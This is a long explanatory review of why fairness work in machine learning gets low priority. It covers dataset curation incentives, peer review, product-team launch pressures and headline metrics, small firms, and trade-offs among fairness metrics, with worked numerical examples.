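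Suppose ten people judge a comment that mocks a dialect. If none of them speaks the dialect, all ten may call the comment harmless, and agreement is perfect. Now suppose three of the ten speak it and find the comment offensive. Only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of judges agree, so agreement drops to 53%. The second panel's labels are more informative, but its score is worse. If the researchers then take a majority vote, the dataset will record the comment as harmless and lose the three dissenting judgments.

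Several curators wanted to preserve this kind of disagreement, but Zhao and colleagues report that reviewers may ask for agreement figures and take a low one as a sign of poor data. They do not say how often this happens or whether it has led to any rejections. The reviewers' concern is reasonable, since careless annotators and confusing instructions also lower agreement. Authors can respond by showing that people agree within each group, as they do in the example, but this requires knowing the annotators' backgrounds. Vendors may refuse to disclose this information, and asking for it may be illegal in some countries.

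Standard data-cleaning methods cause similar difficulties. One curator described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it did not look like perfect English. A team that turns the filter off keeps this text, but then has to explain to reviewers why it looks messy.

Authors also need something to compare their dataset with. One curator's team had collected data from an unusually wide range of places and wanted to show that it was fairer than earlier datasets. They needed a dataset that was already fair to measure this, but none existed. The curator described this as "arguing in circles". A student with a new algorithm can use standard benchmarks to show that it beats earlier methods.

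### How reviewers treat fairness

Few studies have directly measured how reviewers score fairness papers. The closest recent evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who examined 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. ICLR reviewers rate each paper on a ten-point scale, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, use the ratings when deciding what to accept. Papers with the same average rating had different acceptance rates depending on their topic. Among papers rated about 5 in 2026, the typical difference between two topics was 6 percentage points.

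The category for societal and fairness research was one of three with the most extreme disadvantages. The people deciding on these papers may have undervalued them, but the evidence is weak. ICLR used all three labels only in 2024, authors chose the labels themselves, and Xu and colleagues warn that unclear definitions may explain part of the result. They also had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether the papers deserved to do better.

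In 2026, ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 32.5%, compared with 24.6% for ten established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking, even though the two groups had almost the same median ratings. One of the fast-growing topics was test-time scaling, or giving a model more computation while it works on an answer. Fairness was in neither group, but the comparison still gives students a reason to choose the newest topic instead of spending two years on a dataset.

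Review forms mention fairness mainly as a possible fault. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the ICML 2026 form, on which reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review and tick "Discrimination / Bias / Fairness Concerns" as the expertise needed. Both steps are optional. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) includes a form with a similar list and a reference to the NeurIPS code of ethics. On that form, a paper rated "weak accept" should raise no major ethical concerns.

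Review forms like these have a place to report fairness problems, but reviewers can reward a fairness contribution only through the general ratings, where it competes with performance and novelty, the values that dominate highly cited papers. If a paper never mentions group differences, reviewers may also have nothing to flag.

Reviewers may also miss the care that goes into a good dataset. *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, a position paper, argues that many dataset papers lack diversity or rigorous quality control, and that reviewers often overlook these weaknesses. It doesn't measure how often this happens. If the paper is right, a curator who pays for a diverse group of annotators may get no credit for it and still face questions about the low agreement that results.

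A paper's chances of acceptance may depend partly on who reviews it. Xu and colleagues cite the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose organisers matched reviewers to the type of contribution each paper made. Non-mainstream contributions had previously been at a disadvantage, but that year the remaining difference was in their favour. The comparison was not specifically about fairness.

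### Credit after publication

A dataset still costs money to maintain after the paper is published. Some curators store only links to images, to avoid copyright problems, and links break. If the missing images come mostly from one group, a balanced dataset becomes unbalanced, and someone has to find replacements that match the originals. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that no university or company wants to pay for this every year.

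Citations are a poor measure of how much others use a dataset. Curators often could not tell whether a paper that cited theirs had used the data or only referred to the idea. Much of the credit also goes to institutions that are already recognized. One curator said that most public datasets go unused, while the popular ones come from a very small group of elite universities with close ties to industry. Another said that when data comes from poorer countries, the institution that assembles it may take the credit, which leaves people in those countries with less reason to contribute.

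In October 2026, *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* warned that researchers may still put algorithm papers ahead of data contributions. It proposed a shared platform where people could get lasting credit for annotations, maintenance and failure reports, but conceded that a platform cannot change incentives unless conferences, journals, institutions and companies also value data work. A dataset that takes years to earn recognition is a career risk for someone on a short contract, even if it proves useful.

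### Who takes responsibility

According to the curators, fairness is not a top priority for many machine-learning researchers, so the responsibility falls on those who already care about it, either individuals with what one interviewee called "a strong sense of justice and fairness" or members of communities devoted to the subject. One curator had never heard anyone on the team say that a dataset had to be fair. In that person's experience, researchers discussed fairness briefly and then carried on much as before.

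Zhao and colleagues found that a commitment to fairness often brings no outside recognition and may slow a person's research and make resources harder to get. They also describe how people who know about fairness problems feel obliged to deal with them, while people who do not know are excused. This gives busy researchers a reason not to look for such problems.

Researchers who want to build fair datasets may not know where to find guidance. Much of it appears at FAccT and at conferences on human-computer interaction, which many machine-learning researchers do not follow. One curator who had built a fair dataset could not remember coming across any explicit guidelines for doing so.

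The finding about responsibility depends heavily on who was in the sample. Everyone in it had already built a fair dataset, so the study was almost bound to find that people who do this work care about it. A researcher who balanced a dataset because a hospital or funder insisted might not think of it as a fairness project, and so might not have volunteered. The indifferent colleagues appear only in the accounts of people who had reason to be frustrated with them. The sample also leaves out anyone who started a fair dataset and gave up, or who considered what it would take and chose another topic, so the interviews probably understate how many people the obstacles deter.

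## Why product teams put launches and headline metrics first

An engineer who finds that a company's product works badly for one group has to persuade colleagues with a release date to meet and a metric to raise, rather than conference reviewers. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Four worked in machine learning without any such role and could describe how the colleagues being persuaded saw the situation.

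The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. Their account of what happens inside companies rests on the interviews, because they did not watch product teams at work. They approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

### From setting the goal to stopping the launch

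Senior managers set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and choose the headline metric, which many companies call a "North Star" metric. Each team then gets smaller targets, often quarterly, that contribute to that metric. By the time a team starts building, it already has a launch date and a target, and neither normally depends on how well the product works for different groups.

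The product manager divides the team's time and money. Measuring a gap between groups takes staff time, and closing it may require a new dataset or new labels for an old one. When nobody had set money aside for this, responsible-AI staff sometimes asked the product team, whose deadline was already at risk, to pay for it out of the project's budget.

Teams often check for fairness late in a project, after training the model but before releasing it. If a project lasts 12 weeks, a request for more varied training data in week 2 changes the plan, but the same request in week 11 delays the launch. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, and one wondered why teams came to ethics review so late. This was probably because most of the companies did not require them to come earlier. Only a small minority of interviewees described mandatory impact assessments at the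 start of a project, with a committee to review sensitive uses.

At the last step, the decision to launch, responsible-AI staff could usually recommend a delay but not impose one. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a product. A delay causes obvious problems for the manager who orders it, but few people notice the harm it prevents. Formal audits have the same weakness. In a 2022 survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

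Many interviewees said their main problem was this lack of support from leadership. They found product teams mostly agreeable, though product managers often resisted advice that would delay a launch. They also said product managers often held the power over a product because they controlled its resources and schedule. Product managers describe their own role more modestly. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Other staff tend to regard product managers as gatekeepers who decide for themselves what a company releases, but the product managers interviewed described themselves as guardrails who uphold standards their leaders have set. They could review work within the team or protect private data without special support,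 but they needed their leaders' backing to run audits, test for bias or delay a release.

In the survey, some responsible practices were up to fourteen times more likely with committed leaders and organisational principles. This is a correlation, and managers who already do this work may be more likely to notice support for it. Smith and colleagues accepted anyone who used generative AI at work, even just a chatbot, so some respondents may never have released an AI product. Product managers also have an interest in placing responsibility with people above them.

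Still, the two accounts are compatible, because a product manager can decide how the team spends next week but often cannot move the launch date. The product manager is therefore the gatekeeper for a colleague who wants two days of an engineer's time, but has to ask someone else if that colleague wants a two-month delay.

### What the headline metric hides

Fairness work takes time, so launch dates discourage it. Headline metrics would discourage it even if teams had plenty of time, because these metrics give small groups very little weight.

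Suppose a product has a million users. It gives the right result for only 70% of a group that makes up 1% of users, and for 95% of everyone else, so its overall accuracy is 94.75%. The team has time either to close the gap completely or to make the product slightly better for everyone else.

| | Majority (99% of users) | Small group (1%) | All users | Gain in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 95% | 70% | 94.75% | |
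| Close the gap | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.25 points |
| Improve the majority's results | 95.3% | 70% | 95.047% | 0.297 points |

The second project improves the headline metric more, because it prevents 2,970 errors and closing the gap prevents 2,500. A manager could therefore choose it without being careless or prejudiced. But it leaves the small group with an error rate more than six times that of everyone else.

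The choice looks different when the team reports accuracy by group. One project raises accuracy by 25 points for a group the product serves badly, while the other raises it by 0.3 points for people the product already serves well and widens the gap to 25.3 points. If the company had a rule that no group's accuracy may fall more than five points below overall accuracy, the product could launch only with the first project.

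The team may not see the effect of closing the gap in the headline figure. If it measured accuracy on a new random sample of 10,000 users, the overall figure would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, more than the 0.25 points gained. The same sample would include about 100 people from the small group. The 70% accuracy for that group would have a margin of about 9 points, which is wide but still small enough to make a 25-point gap clear. The team may therefore already have the data it needs to find the problem.

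The ranking of the two projects depends on the size of the group. If the group made up 2% of users, closing the gap would add 0.5 points and easily rank first. So a headline metric is least reliable as a guide for the smallest groups, whose data is also likely to be the hardest to collect. The example assumes that both projects take the same amount of work, which favors closing the gap.

Reporting results by demographic group is not enough on its own. When some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees showed engineers software that does this, the engineers asked what figure they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed answer and no legal standard. A team can see a 25-point gap between groups and carry on as before if nobody has decided how large a gap is too large.

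The interviewees also faced an uneven burden of proof. One had been an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm. He had to link the platform to events in the outside world and predict their cost, using data systems not built for the purpose. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

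Some product teams assumed that any fairness work would make their models less accurate or reduce revenue. An interviewee who worked in trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse and harm to users, said he often heard this worry but had not seen it come true. His experience may not apply to other products, but it suggests that some teams reject fairness work because of losses they have not measured.

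### Reorganisations break up the working relationships

Ali and colleagues describe the frequent reorganisation of teams as the third barrier. Many software companies follow Agile, an approach in which developers divide work into small tasks, release often and change direction quickly. Managers may then rearrange teams as readily as they change the product. The intern had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what his predecessors had learned, so he could not tell whether he was repeating their projects.

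Reorganisations disrupt all kinds of work, but fairness work has less protection. A product feature usually has a budget, a schedule and a manager who must deliver it, and all three can survive a change of boss. Fairness work that has none of these depends on personal relationships, such as those with an engineer who has agreed to help or a manager who trusts the person asking. Responsible-AI staff have to rebuild those relationships after each reorganisation.

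There is less evidence for this barrier than for the other two. Several interviewees mentioned reorganisations, but the one detailed account comes from an intern, who would have lacked contacts and background knowledge even without a reorganisation.

### How a company can have a policy and not follow it

Ali and colleagues explain the pattern as decoupling, an idea sociologists developed in the 1970s. Organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders. Daily work may carry on much as before, because the people who wrote the policy are not there to see how the work is done. For example, a school principal can announce a new way of teaching without being in the classroom to check whether teachers use it.

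Decoupling takes two forms. Suppose a bank's policy requires a fairness test for every lending model. If nobody runs the tests, the gap is between policy and practice. If a team runs the test, files the report and launches the model unchanged, the gap is between practice and results. An inspector would quickly notice missing tests, but in the second case the bank could show that it had followed its policy.

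Ali and colleagues argue that AI ethics is especially prone to the second form, because its results are hard to measure and demand for it comes largely from outside the company. Much of their evidence fits the first form at least as well. Most interviewees alluded to a lack of formal process, so there were often no required test results to ignore.

One interviewee, a director at a large technology company, oversaw products that relied heavily on automation. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing everything. He added that each team had its own standards and that fairness issues rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been right that a small central team could not check every product, but in that case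 the fairness team could have little effect on the products he oversaw, however good its work was.

The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI-ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too small and informal a sample to generalize from, and some of the companies may not have had such a team. Still, the replies are relevant because product managers would have to find time for such a team's recommendations.

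Ali and colleagues consider it too simple to call the policies a sham. Their interviewees found most coworkers friendly to the idea of fairness and got some products changed. But the outcome depended on who happened to be on the product team and how persuasive the person raising the issue was, so two similar products at the same company could get very different treatment.

### Eleven engineers, two kinds of adviser

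Ali and colleagues heard mainly from people who ask product teams to do fairness work, whereas *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) covers people who receive such requests. In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 machine-learning engineers and researchers for that paper, at seven companies that each had more than a billion customers a year. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or job advertisements a user sees.

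All the engineers interviewed said their company had a fairness team, although its name varied. The six product managers gave sharply different answers. Engineers who work on some of the world's most visible recommender systems are more likely to encounter such a team, and people who agree to an interview about fairness are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

Even so, all 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half on building and validating models. Most were neutral about changing the balance. One wanted more time for fairness but thought the split made sense because work on "important" metrics did more for the organisation. Another said the harm done by a former employer's platform had not been bad enough to justify spending half the team's time on it. Once a system was live, engineers mainly worried about keeping it running and considered outages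 more urgent than any fairness problem.

The engineers got on far better with the lawyers who advised them than with the fairness specialists, largely because the lawyers got involved earlier. At the start of a project, the legal team reviewed the engineers' requests for data and told them which information about users they could not use. The engineers then wrote their own metrics to look for unfairness in the data, and refined them while testing the model on past records. The fairness team typically joined only after the model had gone live for testing with real users.

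The lawyers joined early, so their advice shaped the plan. The fairness specialists joined mid-project, had to ask what the team's abbreviations meant, and sometimes commented on designs the engineers had already replaced. One engineer said closer cooperation would have been possible if the specialists had joined earlier.

The lawyers were also easier to understand than the fairness specialists. An engineer said that when the lawyers refused something, it was "a clear 'no'", and the team knew the reasons. Some fairness specialists had trained in psychology or communication and used terms that the engineers did not know. They might warn, without explaining why, that part of a model could introduce bias. Sometimes an engineer agreed with the criticism but did not know how to fix the problem.

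Authority probably matters just as much as the clarity and timing that Yan and colleagues emphasise. Engineers could not get their data without the legal team's approval, but most could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's feedback. One engineer said they would normally remove one piece of data from the model if the fairness team asked, but anything that required a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". If engineers had been required to respond to a fairness report before launching, they would have had to make sense of even a badly written one.

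Speed is only part of the explanation, since these companies moved quickly but still waited for their lawyers. Ali and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point when they contrasted the loose process for AI ethics with the checks on privacy and security.

A fairness team could not simply copy the lawyers, however. There is usually a yes-or-no answer to whether a team may use a piece of data, but not to whether a recommender system is fair to thousands of groups of buyers and sellers. Barring a piece of data also does not guarantee equal results, because other data may reveal much the same thing. Some problems appear only when real users respond to the recommendations, so some checks have to wait until the system is live.

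The engineers' praise for lawyers may not hold everywhere either. Earlier studies often found legal teams in conflict with practitioners, because a company that measures unfairness may create evidence against itself. Yan and colleagues interviewed only technical staff, and the fairness specialists might have described the same meetings differently.

Poor records added to the work. About half of the engineers had trouble reusing fairness metrics that colleagues had written for earlier projects, because they could find the old code but no explanation of what it was for. A typical project ended with more than five new metrics. If a company then reorganises the team, the people who could explain those metrics may no longer be there.

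### What has changed since 2019

In Holstein and colleagues' 2019 survey, 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and 21% said it did so "a lot" or "a great deal". Few teams had the means to track fairness. Of the roughly 70 people asked about this, 23% (about 16) said their team had fairness metrics or performance targets, and 20% (about 14) said it ran automated fairness tests.

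Teams searched for security weaknesses in advance but tended to wait for complaints about fairness. One software engineer said you find out "if someone raises hell online". About half of those asked said their team had found a possible fairness problem. Of the rest, 80% suspected there might be problems nobody had detected, so a lack of awareness only partly explains why teams waited.

Teams that did act on unfairness often patched individual faults, for example by blocking certain outputs, and left the underlying cause alone. Several did this to avoid unexpected side effects. A patch is also quick and carries little risk for the launch, but blocking outputs sometimes created new unfairness by harming certain groups.

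The second baseline is *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, for which Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people doing responsible-AI work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on it alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most often, their organisations acted only when the press or regulators pushed them to. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

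Interviewees most often said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and the share of customers who left, and people working on fairness had to describe their results in those terms. Short development cycles made this harder, because a benefit that takes two years to appear cannot count towards a three-month target.

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company with these problems. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, and a veto that anyone could use might bring a company to a standstill. But they had identified a missing authority, the power to stop a system just before its launch.

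Since then, companies have hired more people for fairness work and made more of it routine. Deng and colleagues see this most clearly in studies from 2023 onwards. In 2019, more than half of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees worked alone, but in 2022 every engineer in the recommender study could identify a fairness team.

Authority seems to have changed less. In 2022, specialists still described being called in late and engineers treating most of their advice as optional. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' study, who were working with newer generative AI, still needed leaders' support to run an audit or delay a release. Giving a fairness team a say over launches takes power from managers who already have it, whereas a company can hire the team without changing anyone else's job.

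Because the studies recruited different kinds of people, comparing them suggests a plausible direction of change but does not measure it. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues repeated Holstein and colleagues' question about priority, so their interviews cannot show whether the 36% has shrunk.

### Startups and firms outside big technology

Smaller organisations have fewer layers of management, so the person who notices a problem may be able to act on it. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, found that individual staff there generally had more power to make decisions than staff at large companies, but lacked money, people and established methods. The researchers interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups but also at established firms outside the technology industry, a city government and a venture capital firm. The smallest companies had fewer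 than 15 employees.

Almost all the organisations were worried about releasing a biased model, and the head of one consulting startup called it the "biggest business concern" for companies adopting machine learning. But their methods for finding and reducing bias were underdeveloped. Most tried to collect more varied data but had no systematic way to decide which kinds of variety mattered. The smaller organisations could not afford the consultants that large companies can hire to look for problems.

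Lack of money also made repairs riskier. If a team trains a model several times on the same data, each version has slightly different faults. Large companies often train several versions and release the best, but only the best-resourced company in the study did this. A pet-care startup, whose data was mostly dog videos, could afford to train just one version at a time, so performance could drop unpredictably whenever it added new videos and retrained.

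The startup added new, varied data only when users' needs made it unavoidable. That was a sensible way to keep the product stable during testing. In a finished product, the same caution would make any group missing from the original data wait longest for improvements, and for a lender that group would be people rather than unusual dog breeds.

Two interviewees, one at a healthcare startup and one who invested in startups, described teams using a headline metric, the model's accuracy, to satisfy investors. Hopkins and Booth warn that this may lead a team to make varied data a lower priority. By the same arithmetic as in the 1% example, a startup that needs a better overall figure before its next funding round has good reason to work on its largest group of users. The company may close if the round fails, which puts more pressure on the team than a missed quarterly target would.

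Users' expectations also pushed product teams to put launches and headline metrics first. Two language-learning startups found that people wanted translations at least as good as Google's, which neither could match or afford to buy. Both narrowed what their products did. A company struggling to reach an acceptable standard for its average user has few resources left to find out which users get results below that standard.

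Several interviewees believed that a biased model was still safe if a person could overrule it. The healthcare startup described undetected faults as low risk because the worst result would be a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60, though the patient paying the bill may disagree. Hopkins and Booth point to research showing that people tend to defer to a model even when they would have done better on their own. A company that relies on its users to catch errors saves the cost of testing, but those users may seldom catch them.

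These interviews are more than five years old, and a small firm today can often build on a ready-made model instead of training its own. This saves some of the cost of training, but the firm would still have to pay to test the product on each group of users. Using a ready-made model also makes faults harder to trace. One firm in the study had already stopped using other companies' models because it could not inspect them when something went wrong.

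Boufaied and colleagues more recently interviewed practitioners, mostly in small teams, who also often ranked fairness behind their other goals. This suggests that small teams have the same problem and that large-company bureaucracy is not its whole cause.

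## Disputed definitions, trade-offs and competing concerns

Deadlines, headline metrics and publication incentives explain why fairness gets low priority, but they don't show whether it deserves more. Low priority might be reasonable if nobody could say what a fair model is, if fairness made models much less accurate, or if other problems needed the effort more.

### No agreed target

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk scores were equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received them went on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate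 impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true of the same tool, and that no tool could meet both standards while the groups reoffended at different rates.

Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of people with high-risk scores who reoffend.
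- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk score.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk score.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool gives pN × (1 − FNR) of them a high-risk score. For each of these correct scores there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. A PPV of 0.8, for example, means one wrong score for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong high-risk scores. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, cancels N and gives the false positive rate:

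FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The first term depends on the group, not the tool. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reoffenders | 1,000 | 400 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk score | 700 | 280 |
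| Non-reoffenders | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk score | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A high-risk score is right four times out of five in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk score if they belong to the first group. Equalising the error rates would make precision unequal. If the tool also gave high-risk scores to 17.5% of non-reoffenders in the second group, 280 of its high-risk scores there would be wrong and 280 right, so its precision for that group would drop from 80% to 50%. Precision and error rates can all be equal across the two groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

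In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the same PPV and FNR as in the table, those base rates would produce false positive rates of 18.2% and 11.2%.

An engineer who has to make a model fair needs to know which figures to equalise and how closely. Boufaied and colleagues cite a typical requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. It specifies neither a metric nor a limit. One dataset curator told Zhao and colleagues that the literature contained more than two dozen definitions of fairness. Whether a model counts as fair can also depend on the cut-off for a positive decision. In an experiment in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the cut-off shrank the gap in false positive rates between groups almost to zero while the gap in false negative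 rates approached 100 percentage points, so a team could truthfully report whichever result looked better.

Even people who value fairness may not know which design it favours. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) listed reasons for and against using foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks) in medical imaging, and called fairness an ambiguous value. Very large training datasets could include a wider range of patients, but in their experience most of these models come from a single centre and a single dataset. Methods for reducing bias also tend to work better when developers can change more of the model.

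These are good reasons for engineers to ask which threshold to meet, but the question can be answered. Chouldechova's result rules out exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if a team tolerates small differences, many models come close to equality on all three measures, even when base rates differ moderately. They tested this on five real datasets.

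The formula shows why a tolerance helps. Suppose the base rates are 51% and 39%, as in Broward County, and a court accepts gaps of up to 5 points. A tool could have a PPV of 82% for the first group and 77% for the second, with false negative rates of 32% and 28%. Its false positive rates would be 15.5% and 13.8%, so all three gaps would be within the limit. If the base rates were 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and false negative rates would give false positive rates of 14.9% and 5.4%, and the court would have to accept a much larger gap or decide which measure mattered most.

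That decision can follow from what the model is for. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, distinguish between programmes that help people and decisions that punish them. When a programme offers help, false negatives matter most because they leave out people who need it. In a bail decision, false positives matter most because they lead to detaining someone who would have caused no trouble.

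People without technical training can choose fairness metrics too. For *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants who focused on fair outcomes chose metrics for features such as personal characteristics and set a threshold for each, producing 128 combinations. Only six used the same metric for every feature, which the paper describes as a common practice among AI experts. The participants' choices show that a company could ask the people its product affects instead of waiting for researchers to agree, although they do not show which metric is right.

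The conflict also arises only in products that make yes-or-no predictions about groups with different base rates. If speech recognition software makes errors three times as often for one accent as for another, no theorem prevents its developers from improving the results for the first accent.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Some fairness criteria reduce accuracy as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a tool gave high-risk scores to exactly the 1,000 and 400 reoffenders in the table. Statistical parity would require the same number of high-risk scores in each group, say 700. The tool would then miss 300 reoffenders in the first group and wrongly label 300 people in the second, so its accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%. Chouldechova considers statistical parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending, though it may suit hiring or university admissions.

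In practice, how much performance a model loses when it is made fairer depends on the method and the data. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) reports the least encouraging results, from 17 methods for reducing bias on eight standard tasks. Performance fell in 42% to 66% of cases, depending on how the researchers measured it. Fairness improved in only 46% of cases, and in 25% both fairness and performance got worse. Managers who doubt that a ready-made method will fix a model therefore have some evidence on their side.

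Other experiments have found smaller losses. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), fairness constraints changed accuracy by at most 6 percentage points on five datasets. The paper describes accuracy as stable, but a change of that size might matter to a product team that competes for fractions of a point.

Rodolfa and colleagues found that making models fairer barely reduced their accuracy in four public-policy problems, three of which they had worked on with government agencies. In Johnson County, Kansas, for example, officials could offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. The models the researchers would have chosen on accuracy alone reached at-risk white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than at-risk Black people. The researchers then gave each group its own cut-off, so that the programme would reach equal shares of those at risk while still selecting 500 people. They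 set the cut-offs on past data and tested them on later data.

The other three problems involved housing inspections in San José, pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and classroom projects seeking donations. Precision (here, the share of selected cases that had the problem) changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four. The initial disparities were as large as 250%.

Precision probably fell so little because separate cut-offs change the decision mainly for people near the margin, whose predicted risks are similar. If a programme with 500 places replaces 40 people who each have a 50% chance of needing help with 40 who each have a 45% chance, it can expect to reach two fewer people in need, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points. Precision would fall further if the programme had to pass over people at much greater risk.

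*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one method of setting separate cut-offs for each group in eight evaluations, including lending, healthcare and education. The method narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been larger than 20 percentage points. It also narrowed the gap in the other five when very small groups were left out or the cut-offs were set on data the model had not trained on. However, it widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been smaller than 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports measuring the gap before trying to fix it.

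In these experiments, researchers mostly adjusted models or their outputs without adding information. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) found that better information can improve both accuracy and fairness in property taxes in the United States. Local officials estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner accordingly. When they know little about a home, their estimates drift towards the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes pay too little. Smith and colleagues used data on 26 million sales and measured fairness by how closely the tax burden matched sale prices.

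One study first compared a model that used three characteristics of each home with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The study then added public census data about neighbourhoods to officials' own estimates. There were significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229 of those. Under the study's definition of fairness, a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly fair, so the results provide little evidence about other criteria, such as statistical parity.

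The same study describes a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their tax assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct an error and make the assessments more accurate overall. But if the corrections go mainly to expensive homes, the tax also becomes less fair.

An average can also hide which group an improvement harms. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 44 prediction tasks and measured the results for each group. Depending on the method, favourable decisions for the disadvantaged group rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while those for the advantaged group fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found a worse outcome, called levelling down,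 in which gaps narrowed because results got worse for the better-served group, with no benefit to the other.

A loss for one group can increase political opposition to fairness work, so Chen and colleagues also tried applying a method only to the disadvantaged group. That group's results improved, the other group kept its favourable decisions, and overall performance was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. However, the overall share of favourable decisions rose by about one percentage point. A lender might be able to make a few more loans, but a programme with a fixed number of places could not use this approach.

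Making a model fairer is most likely to reduce its accuracy when the model is already nearly as accurate as its data allows, or when the fairness criterion requires equal outcomes for groups with different base rates. A team that has never broken its results down by group cannot know whether either condition applies to its model.

### Missing group labels

All these calculations require data on which group each person belongs to. Product teams often lack this data and sometimes are not legally allowed to collect it. Some teams treat not having it as a safeguard, an approach called fairness through unawareness, but other information can still largely reveal a person's group.

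A team needs far less data to measure a gap than to apply separate cut-offs. Separate cut-offs require the group of every person the system assesses, whereas measuring a gap requires group labels only for a test sample, such as a few hundred paid volunteers who agree to give their details. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and recruiting them costs money, but a rule against asking every customer about race doesn't necessarily prevent such a test.

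Guessing people's groups is cheaper but can hide differences in accuracy. In the earlier example, a product gave correct results to 95% of users in the majority and 70% of users in a group that made up 1% of the total. If software guessed group membership correctly 80% of the time for both groups, most of the people it assigned to the small group would belong to the majority, because the majority is so much larger. Measured accuracy would be about 94.0% for the supposed small group and 94.9% for everyone else, so the 25-point gap would appear to be less than one point.

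Researchers can sometimes use data about places instead of individuals. Smith and colleagues did not know the race of individual homeowners, so they compared neighbourhoods. Adding census data lowered assessed values, on average, in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black. They warn that the lower values may have gone to homeowners in those neighbourhoods who are not Black, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

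Even with demographic labels, an analysis may not cover everyone. The COMPAS data contained six racial groups, but Chouldechova analysed only the two largest, who made up 85% of the defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues counted people of other or unknown race, 0.4% of their Johnson County data, as white. Both decisions are statistically sensible, since tiny samples produce unreliable rates, but they leave it unknown whether the smallest groups are treated fairly.

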